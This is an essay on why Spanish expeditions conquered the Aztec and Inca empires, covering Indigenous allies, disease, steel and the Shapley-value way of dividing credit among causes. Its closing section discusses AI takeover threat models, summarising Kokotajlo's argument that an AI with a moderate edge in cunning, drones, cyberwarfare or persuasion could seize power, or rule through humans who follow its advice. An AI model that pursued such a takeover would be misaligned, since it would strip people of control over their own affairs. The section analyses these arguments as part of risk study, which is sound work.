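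The fighting lasted about two weeks. The Tlaxcalans could not break the Spanish formation, but the Spaniards could not have kept fighting much longer. Meanwhile, Cortés raided the countryside. He told the king that he had burned more than ten villages, one of them with over 3,000 houses, where the inhabitants had no warriors to help them. He guarded his own camp day and night against similar attacks. He wrote that the Tlaxcalans made peace because they would rather be the king's vassals than see their houses destroyed and their women and children killed. Townsend thinks the burning settled the matter, as Tlaxcala already had one powerful enemy and could not withstand another.

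The Tlaxcalans later described their first meeting with Cortés differently from how he did. In the *Historia de Tlaxcala*, which Diego Muñoz Camargo compiled and took to Spain for Philip II, the picture of the meeting in the pass shows local people giving Cortés turkeys and other food. The Huamantla Map, a bark-paper painting about seven metres long that Otomis from the same area made later in the sixteenth century, also shows gifts, but it includes bearded horsemen cutting off people's heads. Carballo's explanation is that the Tlaxcalans were asking the crown for privileges, so they presented themselves as loyal from the first day. Tlaxcalan accounts of a willing friendship therefore need as much caution as Cortés's account of a frightened surrender.

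The Tlaxcalan alliance with the Spanish faced its hardest test in July 1520, after the Noche Triste, when many of the Tlaxcalans who had gone to Tenochtitlan were dead. Mexica envoys proposed that Tlaxcala join them against the Spanish survivors. Maxixcatzin, who died of smallpox a few months later, argued against the proposal in council. According to Díaz, Xicotencatl the Younger, who had commanded the Tlaxcalan army in 1519, wanted to accept it.

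The Tlaxcalan council had good reasons to refuse to kill the Spaniards. Doing so would have left Tlaxcala alone again against an empire that had been trying to conquer it for forty years, and Tlaxcalan warriors had just helped to attack Cholula and occupy the Mexica capital. The Tlaxcalans may also have asked for concessions. Later in the century, witnesses testified that Cortés had promised them freedom from tribute, a share of the plunder and control of neighbouring towns. The witnesses wanted the crown to honour these promises, so they may have exaggerated them. Within weeks of the council's decision, though, the Spaniards and Tlaxcalans were fighting together around Tepeaca, against towns on Tlaxcala's border that supported the Mexica, and the Tlaxcalans were taking home the spoils.

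Some Tlaxcalans never accepted the alliance. In May 1521, as the armies left for the siege, Xicotencatl the Younger went home without permission, and Cortés had him hanged. Xicotencatl was the leading general of an ally that supplied tens of thousands of men, so hanging him was a large risk. Cortés could take it only because Xicotencatl's rivals in Tlaxcala supported Cortés.

### Texcoco

The ruling family of Texcoco, the second city of the Aztec Empire, was divided over the succession. When the ruler Nezahualpilli died in 1515, Moctezuma backed Cacama, one of Nezahualpilli's sons, to succeed him. Another son, Ixtlilxochitl, took up arms and held the northern part of the kingdom. This split was already four years old when the Spaniards landed.

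When Cortés reached Texcoco at the end of 1520, its ruler, Coanacoch, escaped across the lake to Tenochtitlan with many of his people. Cortés replaced him with a cooperative brother, and Ixtlilxochitl commanded the city's troops in the siege of Tenochtitlan. Cortés told the Spanish king that Ixtlilxochitl arrived with more than 30,000 men, and asked the king to imagine what the defenders felt when they saw vassals, friends and even brothers and sons coming to fight them.

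Tlaxcala had long been an enemy of Tenochtitlan, but Texcoco had been its partner for ninety years. Resentment among subject peoples does not fully explain Texcoco's defection, because its nobles had shared in the empire's tribute. Those who joined Cortés did so mainly to win a family dispute.

The smaller lake towns had less to gain and waited longer. When the people of Xochimilco changed sides during the siege, they asked Cortés to forgive their long delay.

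### The Huanca, the Cañari and the Incas themselves

The science writer Heather Pringle points out in *Francisco Pizarro's Forgotten Army?* (2010) that the Incas had conquered many peoples, from southern Colombia to northern Chile and Argentina, who spoke other languages and resented Inca taxes. The war between Huascar and Atahualpa gave some of them new reasons to hate one side. The Cañari, of what is now southern Ecuador, supported Huascar, and Atahualpa massacred them for it. They joined the Spaniards early and helped them take Quito in 1534.

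The Huanca lived in the Mantaro valley, on the main road from Cajamarca to Cuzco, and had also suffered under Atahualpa's generals. They welcomed Pizarro and fed his army. Around 1560 their lords petitioned the crown for a reward, using records on knotted cords to list the warriors, porters, llamas and maize they had supplied since the beginning of the conquest. The historian Waldemar Espinoza Soriano published these petitions. The lords had an obvious motive to leave nothing out, but their accounts are more detailed than anything the Spaniards wrote about the same help. Mikecz writes that since the 1970s Espinoza Soriano and other historians have shown that thousands of Andean allies repeatedly saved the Spaniards when they were most vulnerable.

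The Incas fought on both sides as well. Atahualpa's general Quisquis held Cuzco in 1533 and had killed many of Huascar's relatives. Manco Inca belonged to Huascar's family, which had lost the civil war, and he joined Pizarro to get rid of Quisquis and take the throne. When Manco turned against the Spaniards three years later, his half-brother Paullu stayed with them, and in 1537 Almagro made Paullu Inca in his place.

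Mikecz uses this history to question the usual explanation for Manco's victories over the relief columns. John Hemming thought the steep country had cancelled out the Spaniards' horses and weapons. Mikecz notes that Manco's armies first overtook some of the columns on roads that Pizarro had used easily in 1533, so the terrain can be only part of the explanation. In 1533 Pizarro travelled with a crowned Inca and a large Andean following, through valleys whose people wanted Atahualpa's army gone. When the relief columns marched in 1536, much of the same country obeyed Manco.

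### How many allies, and what they did

Cortés is the main source for the size of the allied armies in Mexico, and his figures grew. Near the end of the siege he wrote that his 900 Spaniards could not stop more than 150,000 allies from looting, but he had probably lost count by then. Carballo is more cautious and writes of tens of thousands of seasoned warriors from Tlaxcala. Gardiner gives a range of 1 million to 2.6 million people for the Valley of Mexico in 1519. With Tlaxcala and other regions added, 150,000 men would not be impossible, even after smallpox, but they could not all have fought at once on a few causeways and streets.

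Estimates for Peru differ even more. HistoryNet's account of Manco's rebellion puts 196 Spaniards in Cuzco in 1536, with about 500 Chachapoya and Cañari allies. Mikecz gives a similar number of Spaniards but thousands of allies. The lower figure may include only Chachapoya and Cañari warriors, not servants, porters or the Incas who stayed with the Spaniards. Even by that figure, the allies outnumbered the Spaniards by more than two to one.

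Allies did more support work than fighting. Besides the hauling, digging and demolition that the siege required, the Tlaxcalans gave the Spaniards food and a safe place to recover. They also knew the country and how the Mexica fought, which the Spaniards could not have learned quickly. Doña Marina, whom Nahuatl speakers called Malintzin, interpreted for Cortés at nearly every negotiation, and without her and other interpreters he could not have made the alliances. For the Andes, Mikecz traces the movements of native messengers, envoys and spies, whom Spanish authors mentioned only in passing.

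### The dead of Puruchuco

Written accounts leave it unclear how much of the killing the allies did. Some physical evidence comes from Puruchuco, a group of Inca cemeteries about seven miles from the centre of Lima. Starting in 2004, the Peruvian archaeologist Guillermo Cock excavated 72 hastily buried people there. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The first gunshot victim in Americas?* (2007) describes them as lying in shallow graves, wrapped in simple cloth, facing in various directions and without the usual grave goods. More than 400 others in the same cemetery had ritual wrappings and crouched facing east. Cock, quoted on the blog of the tour company Fertur Travel, spoke of about three dozen unusually shallow graves, perhaps because he was describing an earlier stage of the work.

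In *Violence and weapon-related trauma at Puruchuco-Huaquerones, Peru* (2010), Murphy, Gaither, Cock and their colleagues examined the remains of 258 people over the age of 15 from two cemeteries. They found injuries from around the time of death on 48 of them, about 30 of 120 people (25 per cent) at the cemetery called 57AS03 and 18 of 138 (13 per cent) at Huaquerones. Several injuries at 57AS03 matched known wounds from firearms and sixteenth-century European weapons.

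Pringle, reporting on the same study, writes that the wounds from European weapons included holes that fitted the spike on top of a polearm and the beak of a war hammer. Some were possible gunshot wounds, and none were sword slashes. Most of the skull injuries came from blunt force, probably from maces or clubs, and only a few came from Spanish weapons. Pringle wrongly says that all 258 people died violently, but this does not affect her account of the weapons.

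The gunshots made the news, but the clubs matter more for the question of allies. A forensic laboratory in Connecticut tested a plug of bone punched out of one skull and found five or six times as much iron in it as elsewhere in the skull. Melissa Murphy, the bioarchaeologist who led the study, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in 2007 that there was "no real question" about the gunshot. The 2010 paper more cautiously described the injuries as consistent with firearms.

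The link to the siege of Lima is probable but not certain. Cock said it was the only event he could connect with the burials, and a seventeenth-century historian had described a battle in about the same place, near a canal. Murphy called this "certainly a possibility" in 2007, and in *Grave Analysis*, on the website of an American television documentary, she wrote that the deaths probably resulted from the siege. But the cemeteries were in use from about 1470 to 1540, so someone with a crushed skull, unlike someone with a polearm wound, could have died decades before the Spaniards came.

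The violence at Puruchuco seems unusual when compared with evidence from older skeletons. *Skeletal evidence for Inca warfare from the Cuzco region of Peru* covers 454 adults who lived near Cuzco between about 600 and 1532. Only 23, or 5 per cent, had major skull injuries that suggested warfare. The Puruchuco study counted wounds to the whole skeleton, so the rates are not directly comparable, but its rate of one in four is still high.

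If most of the dead did fall in 1536, then Andean warriors probably struck many of the blows. But Spaniards could also have picked up clubs, as Pringle acknowledges, and a horse can crush a skull. A sword thrust to the belly may leave no mark on bone, so a count of skeletal wounds understates the harm done by steel. The burials show that allies very likely took part in the killing, but not how many there were. Drawing on written evidence, the historian María Rostworowski described how the lady of Huaylas, in the northern highlands, sent warriors to help defend Lima because her daughter, a half-sister of Manco, had a child with Pizarro.

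According to a press release for the PBS documentary *The Great Inca Rebellion*, the Spaniards needed years and alliances with thousands of Indian "mercenaries" to defeat the Incas. The time and numbers are right, but "mercenaries" is a poor word for people who were fighting their own wars and, in the case of Huaylas, protecting a grandchild.

### Did Spanish technology hold the alliance together?

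Townsend agrees that the Spaniards would have starved or been defeated without allies, but she argues that technology let them keep those allies. People who had seen a Spanish raid knew that they could not protect their families from the next one and that ships could bring more Spaniards.

Townsend's best evidence comes from the months after the Noche Triste. Cortés attacked towns that were unfriendly to him, and most of them asked for peace. He wrote that they could see how well he treated those who submitted, while he destroyed the others daily. When several towns received envoys from Tenochtitlan, he burned the towns, and the next day three of their chiefs came to promise never to do so again. The Mexica were offering a year's relief from tribute to towns that stayed loyal. Townsend thinks this offer mattered little compared with the immediate threat of horsemen riding through the streets.

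She also connects the alliances with the arrival of ships. Francisco de Aguilar, recalling the autumn of 1520, mentioned that ships had come and then that towns had offered themselves peacefully. The events of the summer of 1521 fit the same pattern. After the Mexica captured and sacrificed some forty Spaniards in the attack on the market-place, many of the allies went home. They are usually said to have come back because the great victory that Mexica priests had promised within eight days did not happen. Cortés, however, reported that a ship had reached Vera Cruz with powder and crossbows, and in the next sentence he wrote that all the surrounding country had come over to him.

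The order of the two sentences does not prove that one event caused the other, and the allies cannot have considered only the news of a single ship. During the eight days, they also saw that the Mexica could win a battle without breaking the siege. A town that wanted to be on the winning side would have considered both.

Tlaxcala's decision to stay allied with the Spaniards in July 1520 is the hardest for Townsend to explain. The Spaniards were at their weakest, and no one could know that ships would come. The Tlaxcalans had seen what Spanish technology could do, but they also had the chance to destroy it. Townsend can reply that the Spaniards had just won at Otumba and that more Spaniards might come. But Tlaxcala had feared the Mexica for much longer, and that fear better explains its loyalty. Her argument is strongest for towns such as those around Tepeaca, which had no great quarrel with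 Tenochtitlan and changed sides under threat.

Technology also did not make the allies obedient. They left when the siege of Tenochtitlan went badly, and in its last days they looted and killed in ways that Cortés said he could not prevent. In Peru, the Spaniards' most important ally, Manco, had seen their weapons at close range for three years. He still went to war against them in 1536, when they had more horses than they had brought to Cajamarca.

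### A Spanish strength or a weakness of the empires?

Resentment of the Mexica was much older than the Spanish landing, but it had not been enough to destroy the empire. Towns had rebelled before, and the Mexica had crushed them one at a time. Gardiner argues that Tlaxcala could have become a real threat only by breaking the ties between the Mexica and the city-states around them, which it had never managed to do.

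The Spanish failed in Florida and Chile for several reasons, one of which was probably that neither place had an empire whose subjects were waiting for it to weaken. Steel and horses seem to have helped the Spanish most against states that already had many enemies.

The Spaniards could unite those enemies partly because the Spaniards were outsiders. The lords of Chalco and Texcoco would probably not have let a Tlaxcalan judge their successions, but they accepted Cortés, who had no part in the old rivalries. His soldiers could also beat a Mexica army in the open, so joining him was less dangerous than rebelling alone. The ability to build alliances was therefore a Spanish advantage, but Cortés could use it only because the Mexica had made so many enemies.

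Exploiting an enemy's divisions worked less well against the Spaniards, although they were badly divided too. The people of Tenochtitlan saw that Cortés and Narváez were rivals, and rose soon after Cortés left for the coast. In Peru, Manco later gave refuge to some of Almagro's defeated followers, who had reason to hate the Pizarros, but they murdered him in the 1540s, hoping to win a pardon.

The allies also misjudged how Spain would rule. Carballo explains that a victorious city-state in central Mexico normally took tribute from others without running their politics, religion or economy. People who helped Cortés could reasonably expect the same arrangement, but Spain was building an empire that ruled directly. The Tlaxcalans fared best. They kept partial autonomy as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the century, and they fought in further Spanish conquests from Central America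 to what is now the south-western United States. The Huanca lords were still asking for their reward a generation after the war. The Cañari, who had lost many people to Atahualpa, served the Spaniards as guards in Cuzco, and a Cañari beheaded Túpac Amaru in 1572.

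## One decisive cause or several combined

No single advantage worked for the Spaniards everywhere, so any explanation of the conquests as a whole has to rank the causes or combine them, and historians have done both.

### The main explanations

Inga Clendinnen asked what about Spaniards, or about Indians, made "so awesomely implausible a victory" possible. Lecture notes from the University of Warwick, which quote her, list five kinds of answer: providence, technology, disease, centralised Indigenous government, and Indigenous division. Providence is the oldest. Stefan Rinke, in *The Changing Interpretation of the Spanish Conquest in the Americas*, writes that the victory led Spanish chroniclers to see their country as the legitimate successor to Rome and to assume that Christian Europeans were superior. Centralised government mainly explains why capturing a ruler was useful. Historians argue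 most about technology, disease and Indigenous division.

Those who treat disease as the main cause follow Crosby and McNeill, and reference works still repeat their view. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* links smallpox to the collapse of Mexica resistance, and adds that the Indigenous population of North America fell by up to 90 per cent in the years after contact. That decline helps to explain how Europeans colonised a continent, but it is poor evidence that disease decided the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521. The case for disease in the war itself is narrower, because smallpox arrived after the first campaign and struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies.

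In *Burying the White Gods*, Camilla Townsend puts technology first. She counts printing presses, ships and navigation tools as technology, along with weapons and horses, and treats disease as an indirect result of the ships and horses. Following Diamond, she traces the gap in technology to farming. People in the Fertile Crescent of western Asia could domesticate protein-rich plants such as wheat and peas early, while Mesoamericans needed thousands of years to turn a nearly useless wild grass into maize. The Mexica had therefore spent less time as settled farmers, the way of life in which technology builds up fastest. But if "technology" covers ships and the diseases they carried, it includes most of the competing explanations, and it comes first partly because of how she defines it.

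The military historian George Raudzens doubted that Europeans won their early colonies by fighting better. In a 1995 article he used the fall of the Aztecs to test the idea of military superiority, and he later argued that Europeans had outpopulated Indigenous peoples more than they had outfought them. In his view, the ability to ship settlers across an ocean mattered more than anything the settlers did in battle. This explanation fits the English colonies in North America better than it fits Mexico, where about 900 Spaniards took part in the siege of Tenochtitlan and settlers could not have outnumbered the Indigenous population by 1521. But it helps explain why Spain kept what Cortés had won.

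Justin Lyons argues in HistoryNet that neither weapons, smallpox nor allies are enough to explain the Spanish victory in Mexico. He credits Cortés's leadership, and his best evidence is Cortés's defeat of Narváez, whose men had the same weapons and outnumbered Cortés's by more than three to one.

Matthew Restall attributes most of the outcome to a combination of disease, native disunity and Spanish steel. In the passage on Far Outliers, he writes that expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. In his account, steel kept the Spaniards alive until allies came, while the next wave of disease disrupted the defence. The events of June 1520 fit his claim, since the Spaniards had steel and allies but no help from smallpox, and they lost the city. They do not prove it, because Cortés came back with ships and a much larger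 alliance, so smallpox was not the only difference.

### Recent histories and a different question

Some historians think the debate starts from a bad question. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Jason Dyck (2024) complained that for most of five centuries scholars had asked how a small group of Spaniards defeated the armies of massive empires. Conquistadors had framed the story that way to make themselves look good. The books belong largely to New Conquest History, a movement that began in the 1990s. Its members read records in Indigenous languages, study the Indigenous and African people who fought beside the Spaniards, and look beyond the Aztec and Inca empires.

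Restall, the best-known of these historians, reissued *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* in 2021 with the text unchanged, but criticised parts of it in an afterword. He now thinks that even the phrase "native allies" is too centred on the Spaniards, because local leaders often made the alliances. Rinke treats the siege as the culmination of a larger Mesoamerican war in his book on the fall of Tenochtitlan. Covey plays down technology and disease in Peru, and Dyck notes Covey's examples of Incas who captured horses and forced Spanish prisoners to make gunpowder.

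Restall's later book on Cortés and Moctezuma goes further. In his review, *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra writes that the book undermines the basic structure of every current history of the conquest. He writes that all of them, including Clendinnen's, rest on the assumption that Cortés led the war and chose to enter Tenochtitlan to rule through its emperor. If that assumption is wrong, explanations that rely on Cortés's generalship are much weaker.

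These histories make the victory look less implausible, since tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala, Texcoco and elsewhere were fighting one city. Hassig had already argued that the war was mostly theirs. But historians who describe it this way still have to explain why the Mexica's enemies succeeded in 1521 after failing for generations, and why Spaniards ended up ruling the winners. To answer both questions, they have to return to steel, ships and disease.

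The new work also makes it harder to say when the Spanish won. In Guatemala, the Kaqchikel Maya first helped Pedro de Alvarado against their neighbours, then rose against him. Documents long believed lost show that one of their kings, Cahí Ymox, led another rising between 1533 and 1535. The causes of Alvarado's early victories would not explain how Spain came to control the Kaqchikels, which took many more years and owed more to his brother Jorge.

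### What "how much did it matter" can mean

Even historians who agree about the facts can disagree about how much a cause mattered, because the question has several meanings.

A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the outcome would probably not have happened. A *sufficient cause* would have produced the outcome without the other factors under discussion. A *share of credit* is the part of the outcome assigned to a factor under some rule that makes the parts add up to the whole. A factor can pass one of these tests and fail another. Oxygen is a but-for cause of every house fire, but it is not sufficient to start one, and few investigators would give it much credit.

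Lyons judges the allies and Cortés by different tests. He says the allies sped up the conquest but cannot have the credit for it, because they would have overthrown the Mexica long before if they had been able to do so by themselves. That shows the allies were not sufficient. He then credits Cortés because victory would have been impossible without him, which is a but-for claim. The allies do at least as well as Cortés on the but-for test, since the Spaniards could hardly have taken the city without them, and Cortés also fails the sufficiency test, because he could not have taken it alone.

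Every but-for claim is about something that did not happen. Ross Hassig (2001), in *Counterfactuals and revisionism in historical explanation*, defends this kind of reasoning, mostly with examples from the conquest of Mexico. He thinks historians should use it to judge which causes were pivotal and to check their causal arguments, not to write fiction. It works only if the historian says what replaces the missing factor. For example, "without Tlaxcala" might mean either that the Tlaxcalans stayed neutral in July 1520 or that they accepted the Mexica offer. Some of the Spaniards might have reached the coast in the first case, but probably none would have in the second.

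### A worked example

The difference between these meanings is easier to see with numbers. All the figures here are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose an expedition can have three advantages: disease among its enemies, disunity among the Indigenous peoples, and steel. The table gives its chance of conquering an empire in two imaginary worlds.

| Factors present | Combined advantages | Single decisive domain |
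|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Disease alone | 0% | 50% |
| Disunity alone, or steel alone | 0% | 0% |
| Disease and one other | 10% | 50% |
| Disunity and steel | 10% | 10% |
| All three | 60% | 60% |

If the conquests resulted from combined advantages, several moderate advantages together achieved what none would have achieved alone. For example, if removing any one of three advantages cut the chance of conquest from 60 per cent to 10, the but-for test would attribute 50 percentage points to each. The total would be 150 points, although there are only 60 to explain. All three advantages are needed for the same 50 points, so the test counts those points three times.

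The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to avoid this in 1953, for dividing what a group of players wins together. His method adds the factors one at a time and records how much each one raises the chance. A factor added first contributes nothing, one added second raises the chance from 0 to 10, and one added last raises it from 10 to 60. Three factors can be added in six different orders, and each factor comes first, second and last in two orders each. Its average contribution, the Shapley value, is therefore (0 + 10 + 50) ÷ 3, or 20 points, and the three values add up to 60.

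In the other world disease is a single decisive domain, meaning one kind of advantage large enough to settle the matter almost regardless of the rest. Disease adds 50 points wherever it comes in the order. It raises the total from 0 to 50 if it comes first or joins one other factor, and from 10 to 60 if it comes last. Steel adds 10 points if it comes last or if it joins disunity before disease is added, and otherwise adds nothing. It therefore adds 10 points in three of the six possible orders, for an average of 5. Disunity also averages 5, for the same reason.

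| Factor | Combined: loss if removed | Combined: average share | Single domain: loss if removed | Single domain: average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | 50 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Disunity | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Steel | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| Sum | 150 | 60 | 70 | 60 |

Removing disease lowers the chance of success by 50 points in both worlds, so proving that Cortés would probably have failed without smallpox would not show that smallpox was decisive on its own. To tell the two worlds apart, one would need to know how an expedition aided by disease would fare without steel, allies or both. Restall's claim that removing any one of the three makes failure likely describes the first world, while ranking disease first requires evidence for the second.

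Shapley's method treats every order as equally likely, but in Mexico the disunity was there before the Spaniards, and steel arrived before smallpox. If a historian credited the causes in that order in the first world, disunity would get nothing, steel 10 points and disease 50, only because disease came last. The shares also depend on how the writer divides up the causes. Suppose success was impossible without all three factors. Each would then get 20 points. If the writer split "steel" into swords and horses, both of them necessary, each of the four factors would get 15, and the weapons' total would rise from 20 to 30 without any change in the war. Townsend's ranking therefore depends heavily on her broad definition of technology.

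### The expeditions that failed

Because historians cannot rerun the conquest of Mexico without smallpox, they can only compare it with other expeditions. Restall says that more expeditions failed than succeeded, and cites Francisco de Montejo's early attempts on Yucatán, the early campaigns in the northern sierra of Oaxaca, and the journey of Gonzalo Pizarro and Francisco de Orellana into Amazonia.

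Montejo had sailed with Cortés in 1519. In 1527 he landed on the east coast of Yucatán with a few hundred men and some horses, but hunger and sickness soon killed many of them. He tried again from the west in 1531. His son occupied a site at Chichén Itzá, but the Maya surrounded it and he had to slip away, and many of the soldiers left when they heard about the gold of Peru. By 1535 the Spaniards had left the peninsula. They had steel, horses and a divided enemy, since the Maya were split among more than a dozen small states, but Montejo lacked a lasting coalition. There was no hated empire for the small states to unite against and no capital whose fall would bring down the rest.

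Montejo's family did much better when they returned in the 1540s. They had the support of the Xiu, a ruling family of western Yucatán that had a bitter feud with the Cocom, another leading family. The Spaniards founded Mérida in 1542 and put down a large revolt in 1546–47. This is the nearest thing to a repeated experiment, because the same family returned to the same peninsula with much the same weapons. But the Maya had also suffered drought, famine and more fighting among themselves in the meantime, so the Xiu alliance was not the only change.

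In the northern sierra of Oaxaca, Cortés's captains attacked Zapotec and Mixe communities in the first years after the fall of Tenochtitlan. The mountains were steep, wet and wooded, which made horses a burden, and the defenders had long lances. The Mexica had little hold on much of the area, so the Spaniards could not present themselves as liberators. They had no permanent base there until 1527, when they founded Villa Alta and settled people from central Mexico beside it to help hold the district.

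Gonzalo Pizarro, another of Francisco's half-brothers, left Quito in 1541 with some 200 Spaniards, a similar number of horses and about 4,000 Andean porters, many of them forced to go. He was looking for cinnamon and gold. When the food ran out, he sent Orellana ahead by boat to find more, and Orellana drifted down the Amazon to the sea. About eighty Spaniards struggled back to Quito the next year with almost no porters. This was hardly a test of conquest, because the expedition had no food supply and no state to take over, and the Andeans were carrying loads rather than fighting a war of their own.

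Dyck describes another failure, Pedro de Alvarado's 1534 expedition from Guatemala to seize the northern part of the Inca empire. Alvarado took more than a thousand Indigenous people whom he had recruited by force, and many of them died of cold crossing the Andes in the snow. He then found that Diego de Almagro had arrived first and founded a town. Alvarado had steel weapons and horses, but his rivals were Spaniards who had them too.

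| Expedition | Steel and horses | Indigenous support | Epidemic among opponents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champotón, 1517 | Steel only | None | None known | Defeat |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | Both | Very large alliance | Yes | Victory |
| Northern Oaxaca, early 1520s | Both, horses of little use | Little local help | Uncertain | Failure at first |
| Montejo in Yucatán, 1527–35 | Both | A few friendly lords | Probably, some years earlier | Withdrawal |
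| Alvarado in Ecuador, 1534 | Both | Forced recruits from Central America | Uncertain | Withdrawal |
| Pizarro and Orellana, 1541–42 | Both | Mostly forced porters | Uncertain | No conquest |
| Montejo family in Yucatán, 1540s | Both | Xiu and others | Probably, some years earlier | Control of much of the north |

The Spanish failures had bold commanders, steel and horses, just as the victories did. Alvarado was as bold as Cortés, and Hernando de Soto had plenty of horses in Florida. Boldness, steel and horses therefore cannot explain why some expeditions succeeded and others failed, though they may still have been necessary. These cases cannot show whether steel was necessary, because every Spanish expedition had it.

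The clearest pattern in the table is that the expeditions with many willing allies did best. The table is almost no help in judging the effect of disease, because nobody recorded whether epidemics had reached most of these places. The expeditions also differed in terrain, food and the wealth on offer, and the wealth matters because Spaniards kept going back to places that promised gold. The amount of evidence varies too. Kevin Terraciano, in his *Foreword* to a collection of essays on the war in Mexico, calls the war easily the best-documented series of events in the history of the early Americas. Historians can follow Cortés almost week by week, but they know some of the failures mainly from a few survivors.

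### Close-run or bound to happen

Clendinnen called the war in Mexico "a close-run thing" and thought that both sides knew it. At several moments a different choice would probably have ended the expedition. Weapons and Warfare's *Tenochtitlán, June 30, 1521*, the opening of an essay by Hassig, identifies one in September 1519, when the Tlaxcalans could have defeated the Spaniards and the Tlaxcalan commander wanted to keep fighting. Another came in July 1520, when the Tlaxcalan council debated the Mexica offer, and a third during the attack on the market-place in 1521. A post on the Oxford University Press blog says that the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards that day and captured 68, about a tenth of the company, and that tens of thousands of the Spaniards' allies then went home.

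Townsend agrees that the Spaniards were desperate more than once, but she thinks it was inevitable that Cortés "or some other soon-to-follow expedition" would conquer the Mexica. This does not contradict Clendinnen, who was writing only about Cortés's expedition.

Both can be right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each expedition had a one in five chance of success, whatever happened to the others. Any particular expedition would probably fail, but the probability that at least one of ten would succeed is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Spain could keep sending expeditions after repeated defeats, and needed to take the Mexica capital only once.

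The calculation assumes that a failed expedition leaves the next one's chances unchanged. If the defenders instead learned enough from each victory to halve the next expedition's chance, from 20 per cent to 10, then to 5, and so on, the total probability of conquest would never rise much above 35 per cent, however many expeditions came. The disagreement between Townsend and her critics is therefore largely about whether time favoured the invaders or the defenders.

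In an essay on the site Weapons and Warfare, Hassig imagines that Cristóbal de Olea had not given his life to save Cortés in the attack on the market-place. Cortés had three lieutenants but no clear second in command, and his men were divided, so Hassig thinks the army would have broken up without him. Its allies would have stayed away, and most of the Spaniards would have died on a 200-mile retreat to the coast. The news would have reached Spain in late 1522 at the earliest. The king would have backed Governor Velázquez, who had wanted trade rather than conquest, and Spain might have settled for a single trading post like Portuguese Macao.

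Hassig thinks a second invasion would have come only in the middle or late 1530s, after the conquest of Peru. By then the Mexica would have punished the towns that had changed sides, and Tlaxcala would have joined them to avoid conquest. They would have had captured swords and crossbows, perhaps some horses, and perhaps Spaniards willing to train them. There was some precedent for Spaniards giving such help. Gonzalo Guerrero, a Spaniard shipwrecked off Yucatán in 1511, became a Maya war leader and refused to come back. Hassig's main point is that the Tlaxcalans had joined Cortés because his men could break an enemy line in a way that they could not, and Spanish help would have been worth much less once the Mexica could do the same.

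Each step is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on all of them. Hassig assumes that Pizarro would still have conquered Peru. But Pizarro would have lacked Cortés's example and the reinforcements that came from Mexico in 1536, and the Caribbean colonies would have lost some 2,000 men. Hassig admits that the Mexica had become fewer and weaker. More epidemics would probably have come through the trading post, even if later. He allows that the empire would have remained loosely organised, so a new invader might still have found discontented towns. Even so, he concludes that a second invasion would have failed and that a third would have needed far more men, guns and horses than the Caribbean could supply.

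Townsend's main argument for inevitability is that the same thing happened repeatedly. She lists Pizarro and the Incas, Soto and the Alabama Indians, and English settlers and the Algonkians, followed much later by Europeans in Africa. Soto is a bad example, because although he won battles, he died on the march and the survivors left without holding any territory. As a list of victories, it also leaves out the peoples who kept the Spaniards away. In the forests of northern Guatemala, the Itza Maya kept their independence until 1697, more than 170 years after Cortés passed through their territory. The Reche in Chile held out even longer.

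## The conquests in arguments about AI takeover

People who fear that an artificial intelligence (AI) system could seize power from humans disagree about how large a lead it would need. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes one extreme, a "decisive strategic advantage" large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Cortés and Pizarro did not have such an advantage, and could not have conquered France. But each landed with a few hundred men and within a few years held the capital of an empire of millions, so some writers on AI cite them as evidence that a moderate lead can be enough.

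### What Kokotajlo was answering

Daniel Kokotajlo made this argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), a blog post for AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. He warned readers that he was not a historian. In a comment under the post, he said he was answering a view he had heard from AI Impacts founder Katja Grace and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, among others. On this view, nobody can take over the world without more power than everyone else combined, so a would-be conqueror must start out very strong, as the United States or China would, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. One laboratory's AI might grow that fast if it improved itself rapidly, but such progress would more likely happen in many places at once.

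Kokotajlo replied that the Spaniards had started with almost nothing. By his reckoning, Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had and knew very little about the country. The conquistadors also fought one another, Cortés against Narváez and the Pizarros against Almagro. He thought their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', "but not that much better". Steel armour, horses and gunpowder were new to the Mexica and the Incas, but a man in armour could still be killed and powder ran out.

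To show that equipment alone was not enough, he imagined Cortés giving all his weapons to 500 local warriors, training them thoroughly and going home. He doubted that they would have taken over Mexico, although they would have known the country far better than Cortés did. He concluded that the Spaniards must also have had more strategic and diplomatic skill, which he attributed to their experience of earlier conquests.

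But besides lacking experience, the 500 warriors would have had no ships to bring them men and horses after a defeat, and they would have caught smallpox like everyone around them. Unlike Cortés, they would also have had old enemies in the country. The thought experiment supports Kokotajlo's claim that equipment was not enough, but it cannot show that skill was the missing factor.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI takeover would not need god-like technology such as swarms of self-replicating nanobots. Better software might be enough, for example for flying military drones, cyberwarfare, analysing intelligence and persuading people. The AI would need only about the same advantage in cunning over its opponents as Cortés had over his, not the ability to talk anyone into anything. Kokotajlo also suggests that both sides might be human. One side would follow the advice of AI systems and win, and by the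 end those systems would be the real rulers.

His own figures for the siege of Tenochtitlan limit what the example can prove. He gives Cortés about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Mexica warriors. Cortés started out very weak, but by 1521 he led a coalition that, on these figures, was about as large as the enemy's army. The conquest of Mexico is therefore good evidence against the claim that a conqueror must begin with great power or build it without help, but much weaker evidence that a conqueror can win while his opponents are still stronger.

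### Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean

Smallpox and civil war complicate the American cases, so Kokotajlo relies heavily on a third case, in which he says neither played a part. In 1506 the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque helped his king plan to seize the main ports of the Indian Ocean and shut out other traders. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and his enemies had more cannon than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo thinks Portuguese ships, armour and guns were somewhat but not dramatically better, and that local allies were crucial here too.

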